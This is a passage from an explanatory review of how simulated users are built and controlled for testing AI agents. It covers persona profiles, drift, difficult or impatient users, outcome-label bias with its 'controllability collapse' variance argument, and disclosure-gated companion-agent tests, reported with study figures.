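- **Writing style.** This includes grammar, spelling, punctuation, sentence fragments and slang.
- **Interaction style.** This includes how thoroughly the person answers, how often they ask for clarification and how they respond to suggestions.

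To choose which attributes to record, Dou and colleagues started with 21 general ones, then had GPT-4o compare ten real conversations with simulated versions and list the differences. The final lists have 29 style attributes for tutoring and 28 for writing. Message length is one of them, and the researchers also tested it separately by giving the simulator a word range. If a person's messages ran from 3 to 43 words, the range was 1 to 45.

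GPT-4o simulated each user, given different parts of the profile, and a GPT-4o rater scored the assistant. Dou and colleagues sorted the conversations into 27 groups by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type. They compared the human and simulated ratings of these groups using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when both sets of ratings rank the groups in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

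| Information given to the simulator | Tutoring interaction | Writing interaction | Finished document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Length range | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Knowledge or preferences | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Writing style | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Interaction style | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Whole profile | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In tutoring, interaction style gave the closest match to human ratings and to whether the student reached the right answer. For document writing, Dou and colleagues recommend the whole profile, but simpler instructions did just as well. A length range alone matched the whole profile on interaction ratings, and preferences alone matched it on document ratings. Together, the range and preferences scored 0.70 on interaction ratings and 0.79 on document ratings. With only 27 groups, differences of a few hundredths mean little.

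Length probably matters so much because the simulator's messages are, by default, much longer than people's. When given only the task, it averaged 90 words per message in tutoring and 124 in writing, whereas people averaged 16 and 33.

Dou and colleagues found that writing style alone added little, which they take as a sign that modern assistants cope well with surface variation. In Chen and colleagues' tests, casual typing also did no harm, but formal requests did. The outcome measures may explain the difference, since a judge's rating of a tutor is less sensitive to a missed step than a check of every required action.

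Profiles were less useful for ranking the nine assistants overall. In tutoring, the simulator given only the task had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, compared with 0.88 for the one with interaction style. In document writing, no version exceeded 0.47, perhaps because people rated most of the assistants almost equally.

The simulator also had an advantage that most designers lack, since each profile came from the conversation it was re-enacting. SimulatorArena therefore shows which details are worth having, but inventing them for a new user may help less. Mehri and colleagues' work suggests this, as they had limited success in applying a person's description to a new task.

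Dou and colleagues compared five models as simulators, and Gemini 2.0 Flash performed slightly better than the other four in document writing. This is another reason to doubt that Gemini models can't follow a persona.

### When style changes the content

Many persona descriptions mix style with disclosure. The rate version of the Anxious Inquirer also "shares full details only when reassured". *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* includes an anxious Gen Z commuter who types fragmented, typo-ridden messages one-handed on a train and refuses to share information too quickly. Nakano and colleagues instructed their long-winded users to talk about things nobody had asked about. As with τ²-Bench's flustered librarian, when an agent scores poorly with such a user, the score doesn't show which trait caused the problem.

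Content can also change without any instruction. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found that changing a simulated user's appetite for risk also changed which colour of phone case it chose. They tested five open models on 477 invented situations and counted a shift when the probabilities of the two options moved by more than 15 percentage points. At most 3.6% of situations shifted when the prompt included a colour preference, but between 37.7% and 76.3% shifted when it specified that the user had no preference. Designers therefore can't assume that describing a detail as unimportant in the prompt will keep it from changing.

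Ren and colleagues measured leaks between preferences, but not leaks from communication style into the hidden goal. Konnelly and colleagues' scores would not detect such a leak either, because they don't measure whether the simulated user asked for the right thing. For example, the request for a keyboard with "maybe" clicky switches would improve the hedging count.

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) describes one safeguard, in which an ordinary program decides which facts the simulated user may reveal and the language model only puts them into words. A separate check then confirms which facts reached the agent.

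### When personas become caricatures

Asking a simulated user for a trait can produce too much of it, and some models overdo a trait even without being asked. When Zhou and colleagues compared people and simulated users on the same τ-bench tasks, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate. Giving GPT-4o a "high" hedging target would raise a rate that may already be too high.

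Correcting one habit can also make others worse. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a persona prompt based on the differences they had found between simulated and human users. Some features moved closer to the human rates, but across 50 tasks the model's overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Longer persona descriptions do not clearly give better control over style. Bhattacharyya and Singla (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that richer personas became harder to tell apart. Simulated users in *PRISM-X* (2026) tended to repeat their persona text. In SimulatorArena, fuller profiles led the simulator to follow fewer of the interaction-style instructions. The simulators also struggled to make grammar mistakes or avoid formal maths notation, even when the profile called for it.

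Steering the model itself may make its writing slightly more like a real user's. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.1 8B away from its assistant role raised its writing-style similarity to real users from 2.18 to 2.46 on SimulatorArena's five-point scale.

Researchers have measured caricature more directly in simulations of social behaviour. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) cites CoMPosT as one of the first frameworks for detecting caricature in these simulations. For customers like Rossi, the comparison with human rates is a more useful test because it shows which features the simulator exaggerates.

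### Drift over a long conversation

A simulated user can also gradually drift out of character. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, measured this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models each played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four language-model judges rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, giving a score of up to 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

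Leins and colleagues tried three remedies, each shown to the simulator just before its next reply:

| Intervention | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder to stay in character | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| Full persona repeated | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| New instruction about the behaviours that had drifted | 18.9 | 87% |

Intervening only after drift appeared worked no better overall than giving the reminder or repeating the persona on a fixed schedule. The tailored instruction worked best, but a second model had to monitor the conversation and write the instruction. Some of the decline may also have come from the conversation itself, since a student who has already described a distracted morning has less reason to mention it again.

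These results concern symptoms rather than wording. *SPASM* (2026) also measures drift, but in the simulated person's concerns, emotions and motivations. Konnelly and colleagues gave the persona only at the start and scored all of a user's messages together, so an Anxious Inquirer who stopped hedging halfway through could still score well. Repeating their word counts for each turn would show how long the style lasts.

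## Controlling willingness to cooperate

A simulated user can be difficult in several ways, and an agent may handle one but not another, so designers divide willingness into parts. Suppose Rossi asks for a keyboard with clicky switches and the agent offers one with quiet switches. His attention to errors determines whether he notices, and his trust determines whether he believes the agent's claim that nothing closer is in stock. If the agent needs three more messages to correct itself, his patience determines how he reacts, and his readiness to leave determines whether he stays until it does. He may also go off topic, for example by asking which keyboard the agent itself prefers.

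### Independent settings in COMPASS

*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) sets some of these parts separately. The benchmark has 281 travel-planning tasks, such as finding the cheapest trip to a national park within a budget. GPT-5 plays the traveller, and a program draws the traveller's settings at random before each conversation.

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Trust | 80% accept the agent's recommendation, 20% ask it to verify its answer |
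| Attention to errors | 50% point out broken requirements, 50% often miss them |
| Speed of disclosure | Slow, medium or fast, a third each |
| Conversation style | Nine styles, from very polite to aggressive |

The draws are independent, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 = 108 types of user. About one traveller in ten (0.2 × 0.5) both questions the agent and tends to miss its mistakes.

At every turn, the program also inserts the result of a check on the agent's latest recommendation into the simulator's prompt and tells the simulator to mention only the violations listed there. GPT-5 therefore doesn't have to pretend to overlook a mistake when it plays an inattentive traveller. Human annotators read 198 of the simulated messages and found checking failures in 0.5%, but invented facts in 6.1%.

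Qin and colleagues found no significant difference in how any of seven agents performed with suspicious and trusting travellers. GPT-5, for example, found one of the best 5% of possible trips for 52.4% of suspicious travellers and 55.6% of trusting ones. But if a fifth of the travellers were suspicious, each agent met only about 56 of them, so a gap of less than about 14 percentage points would have been hard to detect. Some travellers in the trusting group were also told to question everything, because the nine styles include a user who is paranoid about scams and another who demands a justification for every suggestion.

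### Difficult customers who still give every detail

If a difficult user never provides a necessary fact, the agent may fail even if it made no mistakes. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, designed a simulator to avoid this. They started with a cooperative simulated user, GPT-4.1-mini with a τ-bench-style prompt, and added several checks. A language model splits the user's hidden goal into separate pieces of information, and a tracker records which ones the user has conveyed. If the user tries to end the conversation too early, the tracker makes sure the user gives the remaining pieces first. An "ending verifier" also stops the user from leaving while the agent still has something to do or is waiting for a confirmation. Afterwards, GPT-4o-mini checks that the user conveyed all the necessary information, and the researchers rerun any conversation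 that fails this check.

Further modules then make this user difficult in one of four ways.

A user who requests unavailable services has three extra wishes that the agent's tools can't fulfil, such as a window seat on a train when the booking system has no seat selection. The agent should decline these and complete the rest.

A tangential user adds remarks unrelated to the task. A language model writes these remarks to suit a randomly chosen persona and merges them into the user's ordinary messages. If the agent ignores a remark, the user complains.

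An impatient user becomes more likely to have an outburst each time the agent reports that it can't do something, or has all the information it needs but still hasn't finished. The outburst can be abuse, a threat or a demand to hurry up. After the first outburst, the user remains cynical for the rest of the conversation.

The last user sends incomplete messages. Some are extremely short, modelled on real chat logs, and others break off midway, as if the user had pressed Enter too soon. The tracker marks the missing part as unsent so that the user supplies it later. This behaviour is closer to communication style than to willingness, since the user isn't holding anything back on purpose.

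Shim and colleagues tested five agents on 157 τ-bench tasks and 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, an older collection of travel and restaurant dialogues, running each task four times. The average loss below is relative to each agent's success rate with cooperative users.

| User | Average loss | GPT-4.1-mini, success on τ-bench | Qwen3-30B, success on MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | – | 45.5% | 48.3% |
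| Requests unavailable services | 12% | 41.7% | 47.2% |
| Tangential | 29% | 39.5% | 27.2% |
| Impatient | 11% | 45.1% | 41.0% |
| Incomplete messages | 18% | 45.4% | 26.1% |

Chatty users did more damage than angry ones, probably in part because the test limits the agent to 30 steps and complaints about ignored remarks use some of them up. GPT-4.1-nano provoked the most complaints and often ran out of steps. Impatient users made all five agents apologise much more, which Shim and colleagues believe also delayed the task.

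Combining behaviours lowered success further. GPT-4.1-mini's success on MultiWOZ fell from 92.7% to 76.1% when the user was both tangential and prone to incomplete messages. When the researchers described these two behaviours in a prompt, without the extra modules, it fell less, from 93.5% to 87.6%. Nine human judges preferred the version with modules in about 70% of comparisons. They compared only the two simulators, so their preference doesn't show how often real customers behave like this.

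An agent trained only with cooperative users can also do much worse with difficult ones. A three-billion-parameter model trained on cooperative MultiWOZ conversations succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative users but only 61.2% of those who requested unavailable services. Adding all four difficult behaviours to its training data raised these figures to 93.5% and 85.7%.

The checks that make the test fair also limit the behavior it can cover, because they require the simulated user to stay until the conversation is complete. An impatient customer can shout at the agent but can't give up and leave.

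### Faulty requests and hesitant users

A perfectly willing user can still ask for the wrong thing. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT-BENCH*, vary the fault in a request separately from the temperament of the person making it. They began with tasks that at least two of three models could solve from complete instructions, then introduced one of four faults:

- a flaw of intention, which obscures or changes what the user wants;
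- a flaw of premise, which assumes something false;
- a flaw of parameter, such as a missing or wrong value;
- a flaw of expression, meaning ambiguous wording.

The simulated user receives both the original intent and the faulty request, and can therefore put the agent right if it asks.

When agents couldn't ask questions, they lost on average 41% to 50% of their original success rate on operating-system and database tasks, depending on the fault in the request, and 13% to 34% on tasks that used online services. Allowing questions helped on operating-system and database tasks, raising success by about 20 points when a value was missing or wrong. It lowered success on online-service tasks, by 25 points for ambiguous requests. Bao and colleagues found that some agents stopped producing correctly formatted tool calls after they switched to asking questions, and others gave up on problems they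 could have solved alone. Agents also took a high-risk action before clarifying in about 70% of operating-system and database tasks with a false premise or a faulty value.

The simulated users had five personas based on a psychological scale of decision-making styles. These are the average success rates of seven agents:

| Persona | How the user answers | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Hurriedly and on impulse | 70.1% |
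| Intuitive | Vaguely, from gut feeling | 69.8% |
| Rational | Logically and precisely | 67.3% |
| Dependent | By deferring to the agent's suggestions | 65.1% |
| Avoidant | Hesitantly, keeping options open | 56.6% |

Agents did slightly better with the vague intuitive user than with the precise rational one, so imprecise answers alone don't seem to make a user harder to handle. The avoidant user, who resists clarification, was much harder, especially for Llama 4, whose success rate was 41.8% with this user and 68.3% with the spontaneous one. Like τ²-Bench's librarian, though, the avoidant user mixes traits, in this case low willingness and low disclosure.

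### Difficult behaviour learned from people

So far, the designers have decided how difficult their simulated users should be. COMPASS, for example, makes 20% of its simulated travellers suspicious, but this figure is not an estimate of how many real travellers are suspicious. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tries to learn suitable personas from human conversations instead.

The researchers wrote a program that produces up to ten personas for any task. It first chooses traits for all the personas together, so that they differ, and then expands each persona into detailed instructions for the simulator. The starting traits were terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. A language model rewrote the program over as many as 70 rounds, and the search kept versions whose simulated users scored well on two measures.

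Both measures reduce a conversation to 19 numbers, such as words per turn and how often the user pushes back or expresses emotion. To measure human-likeness, a classifier uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the user was a person. To measure coverage, the program calculates the distance from each human conversation to the nearest simulated one, and from each simulated conversation to the nearest human one. Ten copies of the same convincing, complaining user would score well for human-likeness but badly for coverage.

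For customer service, the human data came from the 495 conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected on τ-bench tasks. The retail results were:

| Measure | Default simulator | Ten personas from a single prompt | Evolved personas | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being human, according to the classifier | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Similarity to human reactions to errors | 23% | 25% | 76% | 82% |
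| Judged human by readers | 46.5% | – | 80.4% | 80.0% |

Just asking a model for ten different personas achieved little. The more successful instructions described actions, such as answering only one requested item at a time. The researchers also restarted the search with polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient traits, and it reached a similar human-likeness score (0.84, compared with 0.80 for a contrasting start). This suggests that the friction came from the human data rather than the starting traits.

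The readers' judgments are based on 16 annotators and 87 conversations. The classifier isn't always a good guide, because a simulated user can score as high as a person while handling questions very differently. On general chatbot conversations, the evolved users scored 0.990 for human-likeness and real people scored 0.989. But the similarity score for clarification behaviour was 35% for the evolved users, 37% for the default simulator and 86% for people.

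The researchers also fine-tuned two agents, one on conversations with the default simulator and the other on a mixture that included the evolved personas. In 239 live chats with 36 participants, the agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the agent trained on the default simulator. With roughly 120 chats per agent, this difference could easily be due to chance. The rate of unwanted actions was also lower for the agent trained on the mixture, at 10.2% compared with 18.6%, which is more encouraging. The evolved personas also vary style and disclosure, so willingness may not be the cause of these improvements.

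### Customers who lose interest

The people in those 495 conversations were playing assigned roles. Someone told to return a lamp has no reason to decide halfway through that it isn't worth the trouble. Chen (2026) argues in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that such data cannot show whether simulated users make decisions as real customers do, because the instructions supply the motivation.

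Chen used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for their child. Of these customers, 793 paid. For a sample of 374 conversations, Claude received the real exchange up to a certain point, along with the family's circumstances, and wrote the customer's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding to buy (4). Because both messages follow the same history, differences from earlier turns don't accumulate.

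Simulated messages were too keen by an average of 0.09 steps for customers who eventually bought and 0.40 steps for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of messages and simulated ones in 13.5%, while the share considering a purchase was 21.9% for real non-buyers and 40.1% for simulated ones. Where one real parent had written "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. The share deciding to buy stayed at 4.3%, so the simulator didn't produce extra purchases. It was less accurate for buyers than their small average error suggests, since the share of them considering a purchase rose from 33.7% in real messages to 46.6% in simulated ones.

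After a sales pitch, real customers were considering a purchase 45.3% of the time and simulated ones 75.2%. After a neutral question, the figures were almost the same, 3.5% and 4.7%. Comparing sales tactics on these simulated customers could therefore give misleading results, and an agent trained on them could learn to pitch too much.

Chen also tried telling the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or perfunctory. The average error almost disappeared, but the gap between the two groups remained, with non-buyers now 0.10 steps too keen and buyers 0.19 steps too reluctant. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act disengaged, but not which users should be disengaged.

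The original simulator was too agreeable overall, but the gap that remained after the extra instruction may have a simpler explanation than a failure to imitate people. The simulator knew the conversation history and the family's circumstances, but not how interested the customer privately was. If two customers have had the same conversation so far, the one who won't end up buying will tend to send the cooler reply. Even a simulator that produced the right mix of replies to every history would therefore look too keen next to the non-buyers and too reluctant next to the buyers, which is the pattern the extra instruction produced.

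Despite its title, the study also didn't observe anyone leaving, because each comparison required a real next message. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* tests readiness to leave more directly by having a model predict, after each assistant reply, whether the original user would continue or stop. A fixed limit on the number of messages is unlikely to capture such decisions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people answered fewer questions from an assistant trained with simulated impatient users, and the researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough.

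### Low patience instead of a fixed ending

A designer could close Chen's gap by telling the simulator in advance which customers won't buy. But that simulator couldn't test whether a better agent would have persuaded them. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem, which arises whenever a description of the user includes the outcome of the conversation.

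The main concern is with simulators trained on logged conversations. A language model labels each finished conversation, for example as "ends up frustrated", and the simulator learns to write messages that fit the label. An unhelpful agent may have caused the frustration in the logged conversation. But when a tester later gives the simulator the same label, it will write frustrated messages even if the new agent does everything right.

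This distorts an agent's score. For example, suppose customers buy product 1 80% of the time when an agent recommends it, and product 0 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each product half the time, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A simulator trained on the labels "buys" and "doesn't buy" will also buy half the time if the labels are drawn in the same proportions. If a new agent always recommends product 1, its real success rate would be 80%, but its simulated rate would still be 50%.

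Rewording the label as a personality trait doesn't necessarily help. If a model describes a customer as "easily frustrated" after reading a transcript full of bad answers, the description may reflect the agent's mistakes more than the customer's temperament. Tennenholtz and colleagues cite SimulatorArena as an example of deriving user profiles from finished conversations.

Their alternative is to fix only what could be true before the conversation starts. The designer chooses an initial mood, $z_0$, and a set of reaction rules, $c$. For example, a rule for a low-patience user might make patience drop quickly whenever the agent misunderstands or goes on too long. Like UserLM-R1, the simulator updates the user's state before each message, here using these rules. Whether the user ends up frustrated depends on what the agent does.

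Tennenholtz and colleagues compared the two methods on four shoe-shopping assistants that were not used to train the simulator, with 500 conversations per assistant. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the user became frustrated.

| Assistant | Told to end up frustrated | Low patience | Average patience | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Expert (dry and wordy) | 77.4 | 38.6 | 14.8 | 13.4 |
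| Efficient Matchmaker (very terse) | 75.6 | 32.4 | 16.6 | 11.9 |
| Enthusiastic Rambler (distracted) | 75.2 | 14.6 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| Empathetic Listener (reassuring) | 78.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 8.1 |

All four assistants looked equally bad with the fixed outcome, but with low patience, the Domain Expert frustrated users about four times as often as the Empathetic Listener. The average-patience users came fairly close to real ones. The low-patience users couldn't be compared with real ones because the human data doesn't identify people who were impatient to begin with. The Domain Expert's poor result is also partly due to the rules, which list wordiness as a cause of frustration.

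Shim and colleagues' impatient user already meets the main requirement, since its outbursts depend on the agent's failures and delays. A reluctant buyer could similarly start with little interest and follow rules about which of the agent's answers raise or lower it.

### Controllability collapse

Labels based on outcomes cause a further problem that grows with the length of the conversation. Let $z$ be the label, $h_{t-1}$ the conversation before turn $t$, and $u_t$ the user's next message. Suppose the simulator has perfectly learned how users with label $z$ wrote to the old agent. To find out how well it represents users with the same label who talk to a new agent, compare the two probabilities of the message:

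$$\rho_t = \frac{P^{\text{new}}(u_t \mid h_{t-1}, z)}{P^{\text{old}}(u_t \mid h_{t-1}, z)}.$$

A ratio of 1.25 means the simulator writes this message too rarely, and a ratio of 0.5 means it writes the message twice as often as it should. For a conversation of $T$ turns, the ratios multiply to $W_T = \rho_1 \rho_2 \cdots \rho_T$. A simulator that represents the new conversations correctly has $W_T = 1$ for every conversation.

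Averaged over the messages the simulator writes, $\rho_t$ is always 1, so its average square is 1 plus its variance. Now assume that this variance is at least some positive number $\eta$ at every turn, whatever has happened before. Each turn then multiplies the average square of $W$ by at least $1+\eta$. Since $W_T$ also averages 1, it follows that

$$\text{Var}(W_T) \geq (1+\eta)^T - 1.$$

Tennenholtz and colleagues call this growth "controllability collapse". The proof also assumes that the simulator assigns a nonzero probability to every message a real user might send.

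They illustrate one turn with users who make request A or request B equally often. The old agent satisfied everyone who made request A and half of those who made request B. The label is "satisfied", so two-thirds of the users with this label in the logs made request A. A stricter new agent satisfies 50% of A users and 10% of B users, which means that five-sixths of its satisfied users made request A. The ratios are

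$$\rho(A) = \frac{5/6}{2/3} = 1.25, \qquad \rho(B) = \frac{1/6}{1/3} = 0.5,$$

and their variance is $\frac{2}{3}(0.25)^2 + \frac{1}{3}(0.5)^2 = 0.125$.

If the variance were this large at every turn, $\text{Var}(W_T)$ would be at least 0.8 after five turns, 2.2 after ten and 9.5 after twenty. A tester could try to correct the results by weighting each simulated conversation by its $W_T$, but this would reduce the effective sample size. The usual rule divides the number of conversations by $1+\text{Var}(W_T)$, so 1,000 conversations of twenty turns would count as no more than about 95.

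The assumption about every turn is strong. Tennenholtz and colleagues say that changing the agent guarantees it, but their example covers only the first turn. Once a conversation has made the outcome certain, further messages add no information about the label, so the ratio is 1 and its variance is zero. The geometric growth therefore applies only while messages still add information about the outcome. Initial moods and reaction rules avoid the problem because they don't depend on what the agent will do later. If the simulator has learned them correctly, the ratio is 1 at every turn, even with a new agent.

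As a practical check, Tennenholtz and colleagues measured how much the user's total word count varied between conversations. With fixed labels, this variance was 1.8 times the human figure in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times in those with six or more turns. When the simulator updated the user's state at each turn, the ratio rose only from 1.1 to 1.4. Also giving it the new agent's instructions kept the ratio between 0.99 and 1.07.

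## Controlling what the user reveals and when

A patient, trusting customer can still hold back something the agent needs, as Rossi did when he mentioned the thermostat too late. A designer can let the model decide when to reveal information or write a rule for it. Under the simplest rules, the simulated user reveals information regardless of what the agent does. Under others, disclosure depends on how the agent behaves, as patience does in the reaction rules that Tennenholtz and colleagues wrote.

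### From fixed schedules to reluctant facts

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) takes tasks that tests normally present in a single message and splits each into pieces called shards. The first shard gives the general request, such as asking how long a job will take, and each later shard adds one fact or condition. The simulated user reveals one shard per turn. Split this way, Rossi's request might begin with "I'd like to exchange some things from my order", followed by the keyboard, the clicky switches and eventually the thermostat.

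The next shard arrives whether or not the agent has asked a good question, so the rule tests how well an agent copes with late information but doesn't test its ability to obtain information.

*TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) controls disclosure only in the user's first message. The benchmark has 81 scenarios in which a distressed person talks to an agent that can look up maps, weather, news and other sources. For the first message, the simulated user is prompted to speak tentatively, hint at the problem and leave key details unstated. From the second message on, it follows a standard prompt with no rule about disclosure. It has the full description of the situation throughout, so it can reveal everything in its second message. A third prompt makes the user express doubt whenever the agent states a detail that came from neither the user nor a tool.

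How willingly people share a fact also depends on how it makes them look. *RPS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a simulated client who talks to a lawyer played by the agent. GPT-4o-mini extracted the facts from 1,000 Chinese criminal cases and sorted them into positive, neutral and negative ones for the defendant. The client readily shares positive facts, may share neutral ones depending on the context, and reveals a negative one only when asked an apt and specific question. For example, a defendant might volunteer that he called an ambulance, but not that he threw the first punch.

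Wang and colleagues used this client to train the agent's questioning. Before each question, a trained selector picks a style from a fixed pool, such as open-ended exploration, checking a precise detail or confronting the client with a gap in the story. Its reward is the share of the remaining gap that the answer closes:

$$r_t = \frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{d_{t-1}},$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between what the agent knows after turn $t$ and the full set of facts. Reducing the distance from 0.8 to 0.6 earns 0.25, and so does reducing it from 0.4 to 0.3, so discoveries late in the conversation still count.

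The first test of the idea was a simulation without language, in which each of the three kinds of fact was a cloud of points and the agent had to infer the clouds from the user's answers. The trained agent's final estimate had a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of about 0.01 from the truth, even when the user favoured positive facts. With random queries, the divergence was between 3.36 and 3.51.

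In the legal conversations, the facts the agent collected matched the case file more closely with the trained selector than with any fixed style. The similarity score compares each collected fact with the nearest one in the file and averages the results, so an agent that correctly collected one harmless fact could score as well as one that collected them all. A higher score therefore doesn't show that the agent uncovered more of the damaging facts.

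### Personas and real decisions to share

A designer could also describe the user as someone who worries about privacy and let the model infer what that person would withhold. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well models make such inferences for 1,000 real people from five published surveys. The survey questions were about sharing data with or through AI systems, such as how often the person gives a chatbot their name or phone number. Nine models received different combinations of a person's demographics, experience with AI and stated attitudes to privacy, and predicted that person's answers. On scales with four or five options, only the exact answer counted as correct.

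The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time. On average, giving the models a person's experience and attitudes raised accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points over giving them no information about the person. Larger models, more reasoning and prompts based on theories of privacy made almost no difference.

Stated attitudes alone often predicted answers less accurately than experience with AI alone. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the "privacy paradox", the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. One participant agreed that they were usually bothered when online companies asked for personal information, yet reported often giving chatbots personal identifiers. People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict. The persona improved accuracy most for people with strong privacy concerns and moderate experience, from 33.9% to 42.4%.

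These were survey answers, not disclosures in a conversation, and the scoring counts "sometimes" in place of "often" as completely wrong. Even so, a simulated user with a "private" persona may not withhold what private people withhold. Designers who want a reticent user have more control if they specify which items the user withholds and what prompts the user to reveal them.

### An inventory behind five gates

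*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) specifies such a rule, called a disclosure gate, in enough detail for others to rebuild it. The gate controls the simulated users in a test that *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a month earlier. The test evaluates companion agents, chatbots that people talk to for company and emotional support. With a cooperative simulated user, such an agent can do well just by asking a lot of questions. The gate should reward it for making the user willing to talk.

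Each simulated user has an inventory of things they might say. One persona is a woman whose parents keep pressing her to meet marriage prospects:

| What she could say | Depth | Gate | How she covers it while the gate is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents keep pushing her to marry, and it grates | Surface | Opening | – |
| She does want someone with her | Mid | Felt heard | Laughs it off |
| Her last partner left her, and she isn't over it | Mid | Felt safe | Plays it down |
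| She fears she isn't good enough and will end up alone | Core | Earned deep trust | Talks about it abstractly |

Surface items are mostly facts, mid items are feelings, and core items are deep vulnerabilities. The last item has an extra mark that allows her never to reveal it. She withdraws if the agent sides with her parents or tells her she is no longer young, and her profile lists these as anti-goals. The agent sees only her age, her gender and a summary of any earlier conversation.

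The gates form a ladder with five levels:

| Level | Gate | What the agent has to do | Deepest items available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opening | Nothing | Surface |
| 1 | Asked or natural | Ask a relevant open question, or let the topic continue naturally | Surface |
| 2 | Felt heard | Accurately reflect or name what the user said, without judging the feeling or talking over it with advice | Mid |
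| 3 | Felt safe | Keep this up for at least two exchanges in a row | Mid |
| 4 | Earned deep trust | Also respond to a mid-level disclosure without avoiding it or lecturing | Core |

Under the formal rule, both of the woman's mid items become available at level 2. But the simulator also receives each item's own gate, so it should hold back the break-up until level 3. The user may reveal an available item but does not have to. The rules also require the simulator to start with half a sentence to gauge the response, and not to reveal several items at once.

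### How the agent moves the level

Each of the agent's replies falls into one of eight classes. If $\ell$ is the current level, the class determines the next one:

| Class of reply | New level |
|---|---|
| Makes the user feel heard | $\max(\ell, 2)$ |
| Makes the user feel safe | $\max(\ell, 3)$ if $\ell \geq 2$, otherwise no change |
| Earns deep trust | $4$ if $\ell \geq 3$, otherwise no change |
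| Sustains the existing warmth | No change |
| Rushes into advice | No change |
| Bland | $\min(\ell, 1)$ |
| Touches an anti-goal | $\max(0, \ell - 1)$ |
| Judges or lectures | $\max(0, \ell - 1)$ |

The conditions in the second and third rows stop an agent from skipping gates. No reply raises the level from 0 to 1, so a conversation can reach level 1 only by dropping from a higher level.

Suppose the woman opens by complaining that her parents are on at her about matchmaking again. The conversation might then go like this:

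| The agent's reply | Class | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Says that being pushed again and again must be wearing | Makes her feel heard | 0 → 2 |
| Stays with that feeling and doesn't steer her anywhere | Makes her feel safe | 2 → 3 |
| Tells her she ought to be more grateful | Judges or lectures | 3 → 2 |
| Goes back to listening steadily | Makes her feel safe | 2 → 3 |
| Hears about the break-up without trying to fix it | Earns deep trust | 3 → 4 |
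| Offers a stock phrase and changes the subject | Bland | 4 → 1 |

The lecture counts as a rupture, so the agent drops a level. The woman's replies become shorter and colder, and she covers up whatever she was about to say. One more good reply could have taken the agent from level 3 to level 4, but now it needs two. She can't reveal her fear of ending up alone until level 4, and even then she may keep it to herself.

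The fall from 4 to 1 looks harsh, since a lecture would have lowered the level only to 3. Liu and colleagues based most of the gate on psychological theories, such as social penetration theory, which describes how people reveal more intimate things as a relationship develops. These theories don't cover the effect of a bland reply, so the researchers chose that rule themselves. They wanted to stop an agent from keeping the deepest items available with a long run of perfunctory replies.

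The penalties reverse at the lowest levels. At level 1, a lecture lowers the level to 0, but a bland reply does not lower it. Liu and colleagues consider the lack of a penalty for bland replies at these levels a defect and plan to correct it.

A warm tone isn't enough to earn trust either. In one *CompanionBench* example, a woman is getting married next year and is terrified. An affectionate reply tells her that this is normal and that the couple will be happy. One of her anti-goals is being told that marriage is fine and she is overthinking it, so she withdraws and answers only "mm."

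### Training a simulator to keep the gate

Liu and colleagues used the program that calculates the level to generate training conversations. After each reply from the agent, a model called the director chose the class, the program calculated the level, and the simulator received a private instruction about how deep its disclosures could go. During a test, the trained simulator doesn't get this instruction and has to use the inventory and the rules to judge whether the agent has earned a disclosure. Afterwards, a judge model labels the agent's replies and the user's disclosures, and the program runs through the labels to find disclosures that came too early.

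The agent's overall performance was rated good in only 2.28% of about 31,000 real conversations, so users seldom had the experience that the upper gates require. To provide more examples to learn from, the researchers generated conversations in which the same persona talks to agents that behave consistently, improve, deteriorate or repair a mistake.

To test the result, they ran each persona with a considerate agent and with one that deliberately touched the anti-goals. Let $r_i$ be the deepest layer that persona $i$ reaches, with 0 for surface, 1 for mid and 2 for core. The disclosure contrast for $n$ personas is

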